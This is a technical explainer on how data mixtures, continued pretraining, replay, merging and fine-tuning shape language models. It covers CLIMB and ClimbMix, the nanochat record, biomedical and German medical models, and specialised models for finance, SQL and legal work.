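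A standard clustering program groups documents with similar embeddings into 1,000 clusters. Classifiers then discard the poor clusters, and the program merges the rest into about 20 large ones. A data mixture is now a list of each large cluster's share, adding up to 100%.

Next, the researchers choose 64 mixtures and train a small proxy model with 350 million parameters on each, which takes about 45 processor-hours per model. They score every proxy on validation questions (separate from the test questions) from the benchmarks ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense.

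The third stage fits a predictor, built from many small decision trees, that estimates the score from the shares. Each estimate takes almost no compute, so the predictor can rank a huge number of mixtures that nobody has trained on. For proxies left out of the fitting, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the real scores.

The researchers then draw 32 new mixtures from those the predictor ranks highest, train proxies on them, and refit the predictor on all 96 results. After another round with 16 mixtures, they take the mixture the predictor rates best. Training the 112 proxies takes about 5,000 processor-hours, somewhat less than the 6,400 or so needed to train the large model.

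To compare methods, Diao and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model that they had already pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and trained it on another 40 billion. The model averaged 57.9% on six benchmarks with equal shares for all clusters. It averaged 59.4% with shares from RegMix, an earlier method that amounts to a single round of the same search, and 60.4% with CLIMB's shares. Doubling the number of proxies raised CLIMB's average to 61.1%.

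The search also gave large shares to text that did not look relevant. When the target was MMLU's science and engineering questions, it gave 36% of the mixture to the cluster that most resembled the questions and 61% to a less similar cluster on biology, genetics and astronomy. Methods that select only by similarity would have missed this mixture.

In a longer run, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of the chosen mixture and averaged 53.54% on 12 benchmarks. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the best comparable model, averaged 51.56%, which is 2.0 percentage points lower. CLIMB led on ten of the 12 benchmarks but lost on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, and LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage. The CLIMB model had already been pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, and the two models differ in more than their mixture, so the 2.0-point lead does not measure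 the value of the mixture by itself.

### ClimbMix and the nanochat record

NVIDIA also used the method to build ClimbMix, a corpus for training models from scratch. It contains 400 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 1.2 trillion, which is divided into 20 clusters. According to NVIDIA's *CLIMB* project page, three clusters that hold 18% of the pool get 65% of the weight. They cover technology and maths, genetics and biotechnology, and chemistry and living things. Film and music get 0.2% each.

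Diao and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on ClimbMix and on rival corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's web corpus. They report that ClimbMix gave a clearly higher average score across 12 benchmarks for the same number of tokens, but they show this in a chart and do not state the size of the lead.

An outside test followed in early 2026. nanochat is a small, readable program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, for training a chat model on one machine with eight processors. Its leaderboard ranks changes by the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE. GPT-2 scored 25.65 and originally took 168 hours and about $43,000 to train. The table of records in nanochat reads:

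| Date (2026) | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Faster, less precise arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches |
| 4 March | 2.02 | Corpus changed from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix |

The change of corpus saved 0.74 hours, while the previous two records together saved 0.28. Karpathy writes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that he had tried FineWeb, DCLM and Ai2's Olmo data earlier, all with negative results. A corpus that does better than others in its makers' tests can still do worse in someone else's training program.

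The March entry changed more than the corpus. The network went from 26 layers to 24, training text rose from 8.25 to 9.5 tokens per parameter, and Karpathy retrained the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A smaller network takes less compute per token, so some of the time saved comes directly from its size. But the better corpus probably made the smaller network good enough. The January record also used 24 layers and needed 12 tokens per parameter to pass GPT-2, while 9.5 were enough with ClimbMix, about a fifth fewer.

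The margin was also thin. Karpathy ran the March setup seven times, and the average was 25.71, only 0.06 above GPT-2's score. Three runs fell short of GPT-2, and the best and worst runs were 1.65 apart. Changing the order of the training files alone could shift the result, and he found that the default order was an unlucky one. To guard against this kind of variation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB Data Curation* guide recommends training promising mixtures again with a different random seed before spending a full budget on them.

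Five days later, a run with the same corpus and 24 layers set a new record of 1.80 hours. Its improvements came from an automated research program that Karpathy had run on a smaller model. They saved 0.22 hours, less than a third of what the change to ClimbMix had saved.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

Strict filters discard most of the web, and a long training run can use up what is left. Sedova and colleagues found that repeating the good pages helps for a while. A language model can also produce more text, either by rewriting existing pages, for instance as questions and answers, or by writing new ones from a prompt. A rewritten page puts the same facts in different words, and it can put them in the form that a benchmark uses.

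ClimbMix relies heavily on synthetic text. Diao (2025), in *CLIMB*, a talk on the method, said the starting pool combined 300 billion tokens from a corpus that Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM models, 500 billion from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, and 500 billion of synthetic text made for Nemotron-CC. Synthetic text therefore made up more than a third of the starting pool. The nanochat record run used this partly machine-written corpus in place of real web pages, which may partly explain why ClimbMix succeeded where FineWeb and DCLM had failed. The topic shares could equally be responsible. Separating the two effects would require repeating the run on ClimbMix without its synthetic text.

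The clearest reported gains are in maths. Diao and colleagues point to OLMo 2, Ai2's 2025 model, which improved notably at mathematical reasoning after a late pretraining stage that included synthetic maths problems. That stage also included science references and encyclopedia text, so the gain can't be credited to the synthetic problems alone. Maths also suits synthetic data because a program can check many of the answers. A rewritten history page can't be checked this way, so any mistakes the rewriting model makes go into the corpus. Rewriting also can't supply facts that neither the page nor the rewriting model contains, so it produces more text from a limited supply of good pages without adding much knowledge.

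### Are these corpora fitted to the benchmarks?

Nearly every choice described above was based on benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues kept the rules that raised their average score, including some added specifically to catch up with C4 on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues chose their classifier by its CORE score, and the CLIMB search maximises benchmark scores directly. The objection is that such a corpus is fitted to its benchmarks, so its lead may be a poor guide to its value for other uses.

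Penedo and colleagues compared the losses of models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu models predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better, while the FineWeb models were better on general web pages and Reddit. The educational filter had cut back text about business, law, entertainment and travel. BETR showed the same kind of trade-off on the 39 benchmarks it did not target.

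CLIMB beat Llama-3.2-1B by an average of 4.1 points on the three benchmarks that guided its search, and by 1.3 points on the other nine. The same problem partly affects nanochat, because CORE includes two of those three benchmarks, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag.

Defenders reply that the gains carry over to other tests, and Diao and colleagues' controlled comparison is good evidence for this. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on a mix with either equal shares or CLIMB's shares. CLIMB's shares raised scores by 2.5 points on the three benchmarks used in the search and by 2.4 points on the three that were not. This comparison is much fairer than the one with Llama, where the models also differed in other ways. However, the three unused benchmarks closely resemble the others, and one is the harder half of ARC. On LAMBADA, which is less like them, perplexity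 fell only slightly, from 6.53 to 6.44.

Li and colleagues report that DCLM-Baseline leads on their full set of 53 tasks as well as on the 22 in CORE, and that its MMLU and HellaSwag scores held up after they removed text matching test questions and answer options from the training pages. They also found that small models rank corpora in nearly the same order as large ones, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. That matters for anyone who uses small models as proxies, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the small and large models were scored on the same tests.

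Ai2 has tried to make mixture searches depend less on a few multiple-choice scores, though the choice of tasks still determines which mixture scores best. The study for its OlmixBase method divides DCLM text into 24 topics and tests 1-billion-parameter models on 52 tasks, including maths and code. It scores the models by the probability they assign to the correct answer, which detects smaller improvements than counting right answers does.

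A test in a different format would be more convincing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter DCLM model on public instruction data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended chat answers with those of a reference model. It won 16.6% of comparisons, against 10.4% for Google's Gemma, 17.1% for a Mistral model and 22.9% for Llama 3. On MMLU, the DCLM model had been within 2.5 points of Llama 3. Differences in fine-tuning could explain some of the wider gap in chat, but the result is consistent with the corpus having a real advantage that is somewhat larger on the kind of test used to develop it.

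## How is a general open model turned into a specialist?

Corpora such as DCLM-Baseline and ClimbMix suit general models, but a team that wants a model for medicine, industrial purchasing or music notation needs text from that field. The team can mix this text into pretraining, continue pretraining a finished general model on it, or fine-tune the finished model on a small, carefully chosen set of examples.

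Mixing domain text into pretraining requires a pretraining run, which few teams can afford for a large model. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning start from weights that anyone can download. How well each method works depends mostly on how much domain text exists and how much of the field the general model's training data already covered.

### Continued pretraining on domain text

Much of the later work on continued pretraining builds on experiments by Gururangan and colleagues, who made the biomedical version of RoBERTa described earlier. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer-science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews, making one pass over 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens in each domain. They then fine-tuned the adapted models on eight classification tasks, two per domain, and averaged each score over five random seeds. For every task, they also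 ran the unrelated-domain control described earlier for ChemProt.

| Task (what the model decides) | RoBERTa | Own domain | Unrelated domain | Task text | Own domain, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (how a chemical relates to a protein) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT (role of a sentence in a trial abstract) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC (why one paper cites another) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
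| SciERC (how two scientific terms relate) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| HyperPartisan (whether news is extremely partisan) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (whether a review is useful) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

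Training on text from the task's own domain helped on seven of the eight tasks and made no difference on AGNews. The gains tended to be larger where the domain differed more from RoBERTa's original corpus. Gururangan and colleagues measured this by comparing the 10,000 most common words in each domain with those in text similar to that corpus. News and reviews had a strong overlap, and the four tasks from those domains gained 0 to 1.6 points. Research papers overlapped much less, and their tasks gained 0.4 to 12.4 points. RoBERTa's corpus already contained news, and training on another 6.7 billion tokens of it slightly raised the model's loss on other news articles, from 1.08 to 1.16.

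Continued pretraining on domain text also helped more when labelled examples were scarce. On RCT, it added 0.4 points with the full training set and 3.2 points, from 79.3 to 82.5, with only 500 labelled examples.

Extra training on text from an unrelated domain usually lowered scores. Scores fell on five tasks, stayed the same on Helpfulness and rose slightly on the two computer-science tasks.

As a way to set records, the method had mixed success. Gururangan and colleagues list a previous best result for seven of the tasks, and their adapted models beat it on only one, ACL-ARC, where the best had been 71.0. That was also one of the noisier tests. It has 139 test items, and the scores of the unadapted model had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five seeds. (HyperPartisan, with 65 test articles, is noisier still.)

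### Adapting to the task itself

The "task text" column in the table comes from a variant that Gururangan and colleagues call task-adaptive pretraining. It removes the labels from the task's own training examples and runs the hidden-word exercise on the remaining text. There is very little of this text, so they went over it 100 times, hiding different words on each pass. For RCT with 500 labelled examples, this was nearly 60 times faster than adapting to the whole biomedical corpus. Task text also scored higher than domain text on five of the eight tasks. Using domain text first and then task text gave the best result on seven.

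However, the adaptation fits only one task. A model adapted to RCT's text and then fine-tuned on ChemProt scored 80.4, below the 81.9 of plain RoBERTa, although both tasks use biomedical abstracts.

A middle course is to search the domain corpus for text that resembles the task. The researchers turned ChemProt, RCT and ACL-ARC sentences into embeddings, found the closest sentences among a million from the domain, and added those to the task text. With 500 neighbours per task sentence, ACL-ARC reached 75.5, as good as the score from the full 8.1 billion tokens of computer-science papers. RCT with 500 labels reached 81.7 with 24 megabytes of text and 82.5 with the full 47-gigabyte corpus. At least for these narrow tasks, most of the benefit of a large domain corpus came from a tiny part of it. A team that wants one model for many tasks in a field would still need the whole corpus.

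### Training from scratch on a single domain

Continued pretraining keeps the general model's tokenizer. BERT's tokenizer, built from Wikipedia and books, splits the drug name "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021), Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued that a field with as much text as biomedicine can avoid this handicap. They built a new tokenizer from 14 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and trained a model with BERT's architecture from scratch on the same abstracts. Training took about five days on one machine with 16 processors.

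They compared their model, PubMedBERT, with models first trained on general text, using BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets. All the runs below used the same amount of computation except the one marked "half".

| Pretraining text | Tokenizer | Computation | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and Wikipedia, then PubMed (BioBERT) | General | Full | 80.34 |
| Books and Wikipedia, then PubMed | PubMed | Full | 80.03 |
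| PubMed only | PubMed | Half | 80.23 |
| PubMed only (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | Full | 81.16 |

General text seems to have added nothing here. With the same tokenizer, a model trained only on PubMed needed half the computation to match one trained on both general text and PubMed, and it scored 1.1 points higher with the full amount. BERT scored 76.11 and RoBERTa, trained on a much larger general corpus, scored 76.46, so training on some kind of biomedical text mattered far more than whether the model also trained on general text.

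The lead of 1.1 points is also fragile. BLURB averages six kinds of task with equal weight, and nearly all the lead comes from two small test sets: BioASQ, with 140 questions (79.0 against 87.6), and a set of 20 sentence pairs (89.9 against 92.3). The two routes finished within 0.2 points of each other on average at recognising chemical, disease and gene names, the task with the most test data. PubMedBERT's score also depends partly on hiding whole words during training, where older models could hide fragments. Without that change it scored 79.62, below BioBERT.

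More text did not automatically help either. When Gu and colleagues added full-text papers, the corpus grew more than fivefold but the score fell to 80.91. It rose to 81.42 only after they trained for 60% longer. Most of the test datasets consist of abstracts, so full papers are a slightly worse match.

By 2026, continued pretraining could start from a better general model. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, started with ModernBERT, a newer general model of the same type whose corpus already included scientific literature. Before further training, it averaged 74.9 on 11 English biomedical and clinical tasks, compared with 77.0 for PubMedBERT. Continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens raised its average to 77.3 with the usual method of predicting hidden words, and to 77.8 when the researchers switched it to predicting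 every next word for most of the run and then back. A larger version reached 78.7.

PubMedBERT still leads on some tests of recognising names in abstracts. Much of the newer model's advantage comes from clinical records, which it can read 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with PubMedBERT's 512. The comparison shows that a team can now match PubMedBERT without starting from scratch, but it doesn't show whether continuing from an existing model is better, because the architecture changed too. The French results fit the older finding that further training helps more when the new material is further from what the model has already seen. The French starting model had seen no dedicated biomedical sources, and the same treatment raised its average by 4.9 points, compared with 2.9 in English.

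### Mixing a small domain set into pretraining

Few fields have 14 million abstracts to train on. A firm's contracts or a hospital's notes may run to a few hundred million tokens, far too few to pretrain on alone, so developers usually save them for fine-tuning a finished model. In 2026 researchers at a company that sells data curation tested whether the same text works better when mixed in small amounts throughout pretraining. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the fine-tuning baseline was fair because the researchers tuned its learning rate and let it make as many passes over the domain text as improved its results.

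Researchers used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music in text notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, a mix of general text and 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% domain text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same domain set, stopping when the loss on held-out domain text began to rise. The 0% models were therefore trained on domain text only during fine-tuning.

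Since the domain set is small, pretraining has to repeat it. The number of passes E depends on the total tokens T, the domain share δ and the size of the domain set D:

E = T × δ / D

At a 5% share, that is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes. At 1% it is about 7.

| Domain | Fall in loss, compared with fine-tuning only | Compute multiplier | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
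|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 | 23% |

The losses differ by very little, but loss falls so slowly late in training that even a small improvement takes a lot of computation to achieve. For music, early mixing needed only about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the loss that the usual plan reached with 200 billion. The last column shows a model three times as large, pretrained on general text only and fine-tuned in the same way. The small model with early mixing beat it on proofs, but the larger model kept most of its lead on chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text.

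A 2% share also raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests, by up to 6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on a music theory test.

A model can benefit from going over the same text 33 times in pretraining, but fine-tuning on that text leads to overfitting after about five passes. The loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on new text from the same field rises, because the model is memorising particular documents. In fine-tuning, every batch consists of domain text, so nothing counteracts a parameter change that only helps the model recall one document. In pretraining, at least 95% of each batch is general text, and such a change will usually raise the loss on the rest of the batch. Mixing in domain text early also shortens the fine-tuning stage. The mixed models started fine-tuning with a lower domain loss, needed less adjustment and lost less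 of their general ability.

With only 3 million domain tokens, the formula gives 67 passes even at a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run, and the researchers found that mixing in sets this small could give worse results than fine-tuning alone. For a set of 30 million tokens, they got better results by pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and mixing in 1% domain text only for the last 20 billion, which makes about 7 passes.

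The best share of specialised data falls as the run gets longer. For music, 10% was best in runs under about 30 billion tokens, but the model began to overfit at around 50 billion, or 17 passes over the music data. That is close to the 15 to 20 passes that Sedova and colleagues found best for repeated target text.

To check that the gain comes from the difference between the specialised data and the general corpus, the team trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining corpus. Mixing in translated sentences early improved the loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the corpus and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

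Early mixing requires a pretraining run, and pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model this way costs more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model is cheaper to run, however, and the team estimates that it breaks even after about 1 trillion tokens of use. Early mixing therefore makes sense for a small model with many users. A firm that needs a few thousand documents summarised each month would do better to fine-tune a model it can download.

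### Forgetting, and replay as a remedy

When a finished general model is trained further on text from one domain alone, every other domain's weight drops to zero in the weighted average of domain losses given earlier. The loss then no longer penalises changes that damage the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic or French. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing general text into the later stage of training.

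To make its procurement model of September 2026, Alibaba continued pretraining a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a pool of about 40 billion tokens of industrial text and 60 billion of general text (*IndustryLLM*, 2026). The industrial text includes technical standards, product records and buyers' enquiries. It supplied 40% of the tokens in the main phase, a share chosen through small trial runs. In the final phase its share fell to 20%, and the general text was weighted towards maths, code and logic.

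The form of the domain text also affected forgetting. Alibaba's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on the raw industrial documents, on versions rewritten in a single style, and on versions rewritten in several genres and styles. Scores on the team's own industrial benchmark rose by 2.5, 5.1 and 6.7 points respectively. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the raw-text model scored 63.5, the single-style model 62.6 and the many-style model 63.8.

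Replay also helps with the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. They mixed general text into fine-tuning and estimated how much more target text ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. With the right amount of general text, the answer was 1.87 times as much for instruction following, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code. They suggest that replay reduces two problems, a brief instability when fine-tuning begins and overfitting to a small sample. If overfitting is the main one, replay works for much the same reason as early mixing.

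If half the training steps go to replaying general text, the run needs twice as many steps, which is usually practical for fine-tuning. Replay also works when a model's original training corpus is private, because a similar public corpus can replace it. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl. Adding general text from a public corpus improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. When they trained Llama to navigate websites from recorded demonstrations, adding ordinary instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%.

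The early-mixing team also tried replay, which slowed overfitting but didn't close the gap. Kotha and Liang's results are more mixed. Replay alone captured 67% of the gain for maths and 46% for instructions (on a logarithmic scale) that they got when they could also move target text into pretraining. For code, it captured all of the gain. This counts against the idea that remote domains need early mixing most, because their general corpus excludes code, making it the domain furthest from that corpus. The two teams' results may differ because of the size of the target sets. Kotha and Liang's held 4 million tokens, about the size at which the other team also found early mixing useless or worse.

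### Merging, and the German medical models

Merging is a cheaper way to recover lost abilities, since it needs no further training. It combines the parameters of the specialised model with those of the general model it came from. The simplest version takes an average. A common refinement, spherical interpolation, treats each block of parameters as a vector and moves along the arc between the two versions:

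merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × original + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × specialised

Ω is the angle between the two vectors, and t runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the specialised model). If the vectors are equally long and 60 degrees apart, their plain average is 13% shorter than either. Spherical interpolation at t = 0.5 preserves the length by giving each vector a weight of 0.577 instead of 0.5.

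In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used both steps to build German medical models at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. Data-protection rules make it hard for hospitals to send records to an outside service, so they need models small enough to run on their own machines, and German medical text is scarce. The team trained a small classifier on a large model's labels to find medical pages on the German web, much as Penedo and colleagues filtered the web for FineWeb-Edu. They kept 7.3 million of 428 million pages, or about 10 billion tokens. They then continued pretraining three chat models for two passes over this text and merged each with its original.

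The table gives average accuracy on four German medical tests and on five general tests in German. It also gives separate results for one of those five, the German version of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Each cell shows scores for the original model, the model after continued pretraining, and the merged model.

| Model | Medical tests | General tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 49.7 → 56.3 → 56.5 | 47.7 → 50.2 → 50.8 | 11.2 → 11.6 → 13.3 |
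| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1 → 64.9 → 65.3 | 60.5 → 62.6 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 63.4 → 66.9 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9 → 73.5 → 74.9 | 70.8 → 68.4 → 70.1 | 65.0 → 53.8 → 56.9 |

The small models gained about 6 points on medicine and lost nothing on the general tests. The large one gained 3 points on medicine after merging. It lost 11 points on school maths, and merging recovered only 3 of those. Doll and colleagues write that the medical models consistently outperform their base versions on general tests, which is true of the averages for the 7-billion-parameter models but not of the largest model. They did not use replay, which might have reduced the loss in maths.

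To test how much of the gain came from medical content, a control run trained Qwen2.5 on the same quantity of unfiltered German web text, in which fewer than one page in a hundred was medical. Its average score on the medical tests still rose by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the filtered text. Nearly half of the improvement may therefore come from more German text, which would also explain why the small models improved on general tests. On one of the four medical tests, a translated set of exam questions, the model trained on unfiltered text did slightly better than the one trained on medical text.

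The medical models did less well on longer answers than on multiple choice. Doll and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose between pairs of answers to medical questions. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen won 9% of comparisons against the original 24-billion-parameter Mistral, and Qwen's merged medical version won 31%. This was a large improvement, but the specialist still lost most of the time to a general model three times its size. The merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its own original. The medical version of the small Mistral also switched languages in the middle of 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original. Qwen did not develop this problem.

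### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Continued pretraining uses billions of tokens, but in early 2025 two projects reported that about a thousand examples were enough for mathematical reasoning. OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing how it was trained, and many groups were trying to reproduce it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 50% to 57% without changing its parameters.

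*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples, well above the scores of earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied more broadly which recipes produce good training data for reasoning models.

These scores are now out of date. Alibaba's procurement model, which wasn't built for mathematics, scored 80.0 on the 2026 AIME while activating only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The small training sets are still interesting because of what they suggest about where a skill comes from.

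One interpretation is that a thousand examples are too few to teach competition mathematics, so fine-tuning must have brought out an ability the model already had. The LIMO team hypothesises that pretraining supplies the mathematical knowledge and that a few detailed solutions show the model how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the s1 work, goes further and concludes from the result that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. The effect of adding "Wait" fits this interpretation, because making a model continue can't teach it anything new.

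However, the evidence does not establish that the ability came from pretraining. s1 started from the chat version of Qwen2.5, which had already been through Alibaba's post-training. The ability may have come from that stage, and anyone without Alibaba's data would struggle to tell. A cleaner test would fine-tune several models on the same thousand examples, using models whose entire training text is public and whose pretraining differs only in how much mathematics it contains. If the examples only bring out an existing skill, they should do little for a model that saw hardly any mathematics in pretraining.

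The early-mixing experiments come closest to such a test. Models trained on mathematical proofs during pretraining scored up to 6 points higher on MATH than models trained on the same proofs only in fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning cannot fully make up for what pretraining left out. But those models had 1 billion parameters and trained on proofs rather than worked solutions. In contrast, Kotha and Liang found that their models learned code about as well from late training as from early training.

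Facts are a simpler case than skills, because a model can't recall a fact it never saw in training. Alibaba's team trained two 2-billion-parameter models on the same 2 billion tokens of industrial text, but for the second model, a language model had first corrected errors affecting about 2% of the tokens. When choosing between the wrong and corrected versions of a statement, the first model picked the correction 52% of the time, about chance, and the second 66%. The team did not randomise the order of the two options, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the full-size model, continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning turned buyers' requests into correct structured queries 3.0 percentage points more often than fine-tuning alone (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.9). A thousand good examples may be enough when a model already has the knowledge and lacks only the method, but a model that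 lacks the vocabulary and facts of a trade needs text from that trade.

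## When do specialised open models beat the strongest general ones?

Doll and colleagues' medical Qwen improved a great deal but still lost most comparisons with a general model three times its size. A hospital or bank choosing a model today can also rent a frontier model, one of the strongest general models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is harder to beat. In results published from 2023 to 2026, specialised models sometimes beat the best general models and sometimes lose to them. To interpret each result, it helps to know the scores of the specialised model, the best general model and the untuned base, which is the open model before its extra training. Without the untuned base's score, a win may only show that the team started from a strong model.

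### Wins from better labels

Bridgewater, a hedge fund, wanted a model to sort the documents that reach its investors every day. Its researchers described the result in June 2026 in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from Thinking Machines, a start-up that sells the fine-tuning service they used. The researchers defined six tasks. Three are yes-or-no questions about a document, such as whether a central-bank paper signals the direction of interest rates. The others require the model to separate routine material from new analysis, for instance by marking where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors decided the correct answers. For example, they judged an article on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one on his threat of new China tariffs relevant.

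Given a plain description of each task, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and replaced one yes-or-no label with three labels (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, irrelevant). These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and the best frontier model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods for improving the prompt did not raise accuracy further.

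Outside contractors had labelled the first training set, and models trained on it did poorly because many of the labels were wrong. To save the investors' time, the researchers trained a model on the contractors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where its label differed from the contractors'. They kept a separate test set for the final scores.

The base model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. The researchers began with a basic form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each item with the group's average. Then they made three changes:

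- Each training batch held one task, and batches rotated through the six tasks.
- A new loss function capped how strongly any one sampled answer could change the model.
- The model lost reward for drifting away from a "teacher", which was an earlier copy of itself.

The adjusted reward for an answer is

r = reward − β × average(ln p_student − ln p_teacher)

and training strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its r exceeds the group's average. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.2 and two answers both earn a reward of 1. If the student's average log-probability exceeds the teacher's by 0.5 on one answer and by 0.1 on the other, the adjusted rewards are 0.90 and 0.98. Training then favours the answer that the teacher also finds likely. Every 20 steps the current model became the new teacher, but only if its validation accuracy had reached a new high.

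| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-235B | 44.8% |
| Qwen, basic reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model | 78.2% |
| Qwen, full recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe without rotating batches | 72.2% |
| Full recipe without the capped loss | 74.6% |
| Full recipe without a teacher | 72.4% |
| Full recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

The full recipe made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run. When Qwen was trained on the same labels with the basic method, it came within five points of the frontier model but didn't beat it. Removing any one of the recipe's three changes also lowered the score to near the basic method's. Beating the frontier model therefore took a good training method as well as the labels.

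Thinking Machines gives neither the size of the labelled set nor the score of a model trained on the uncorrected labels, so outsiders can't tell how much the investors' corrections helped. It also doesn't say which prompt the untuned Qwen received. If it was the plain one, some of the jump from 44.8% to 73.5% may come from better instructions, which alone raised the frontier models' scores by about 25 points. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that Thinking Machines and Bridgewater both have something to sell.

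*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026), which shares a researcher with the Bridgewater study, did measure the value of corrected labels. The team trained models to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. They audited 2,500 examples from BIRD, a public training set for this task, and found errors in more than half of the reference queries. OpenAI's o3, which helped with the audit, caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged. The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B once on the corrected examples and once on the original ones. The corrected examples raised accuracy by 16% on a corrected BIRD test, and by 12% and 14% on two harder benchmarks that the team had not edited. Because only the training labels differed between the two runs, this is the clearest evidence among the wins that data caused the gain.

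Zhu and colleagues' best model started from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, and reached 88.6% on the corrected test with clean data alone, while frontier models score in the mid-80s. A better training reward raised the score to 91.4%. The usual reward is 1 whenever the model's query returns the same result as the reference query on one test database, but in a pilot run 32.8% of such rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference. One query averaged the prices of single items when the question was about whole orders, and it passed because every order in that database happened to contain one item. The team reduced the reward in such cases. They do not discuss an untuned Kimi K2.6, so the gain over the base model is unclear. They also report that the model beats humans, by 92.97% to 92.96%, when its answer is chosen by a vote among 16 attempts. However, the human figure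 is for the original BIRD, and the model's is for a version that they helped to correct.

### Legal work and the software around the model

Sorting documents produces short answers that are easy to mark. Legal work involves reading a client's files and drafting a memo or contract, and the score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its files and tools and determines when a task is over.

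In August 2026 Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, announced Tenet, a version of the open-weight model Kimi K3 post-trained for legal work. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks. Each consists of a short request from a law-firm partner, a set of client files and about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. Another language model marks the work against the criteria, and those marks are the reward in training. Training took two months on about 150 processors. The tasks came from synthetic, public and expert-written data, and Harvey used no customer data.

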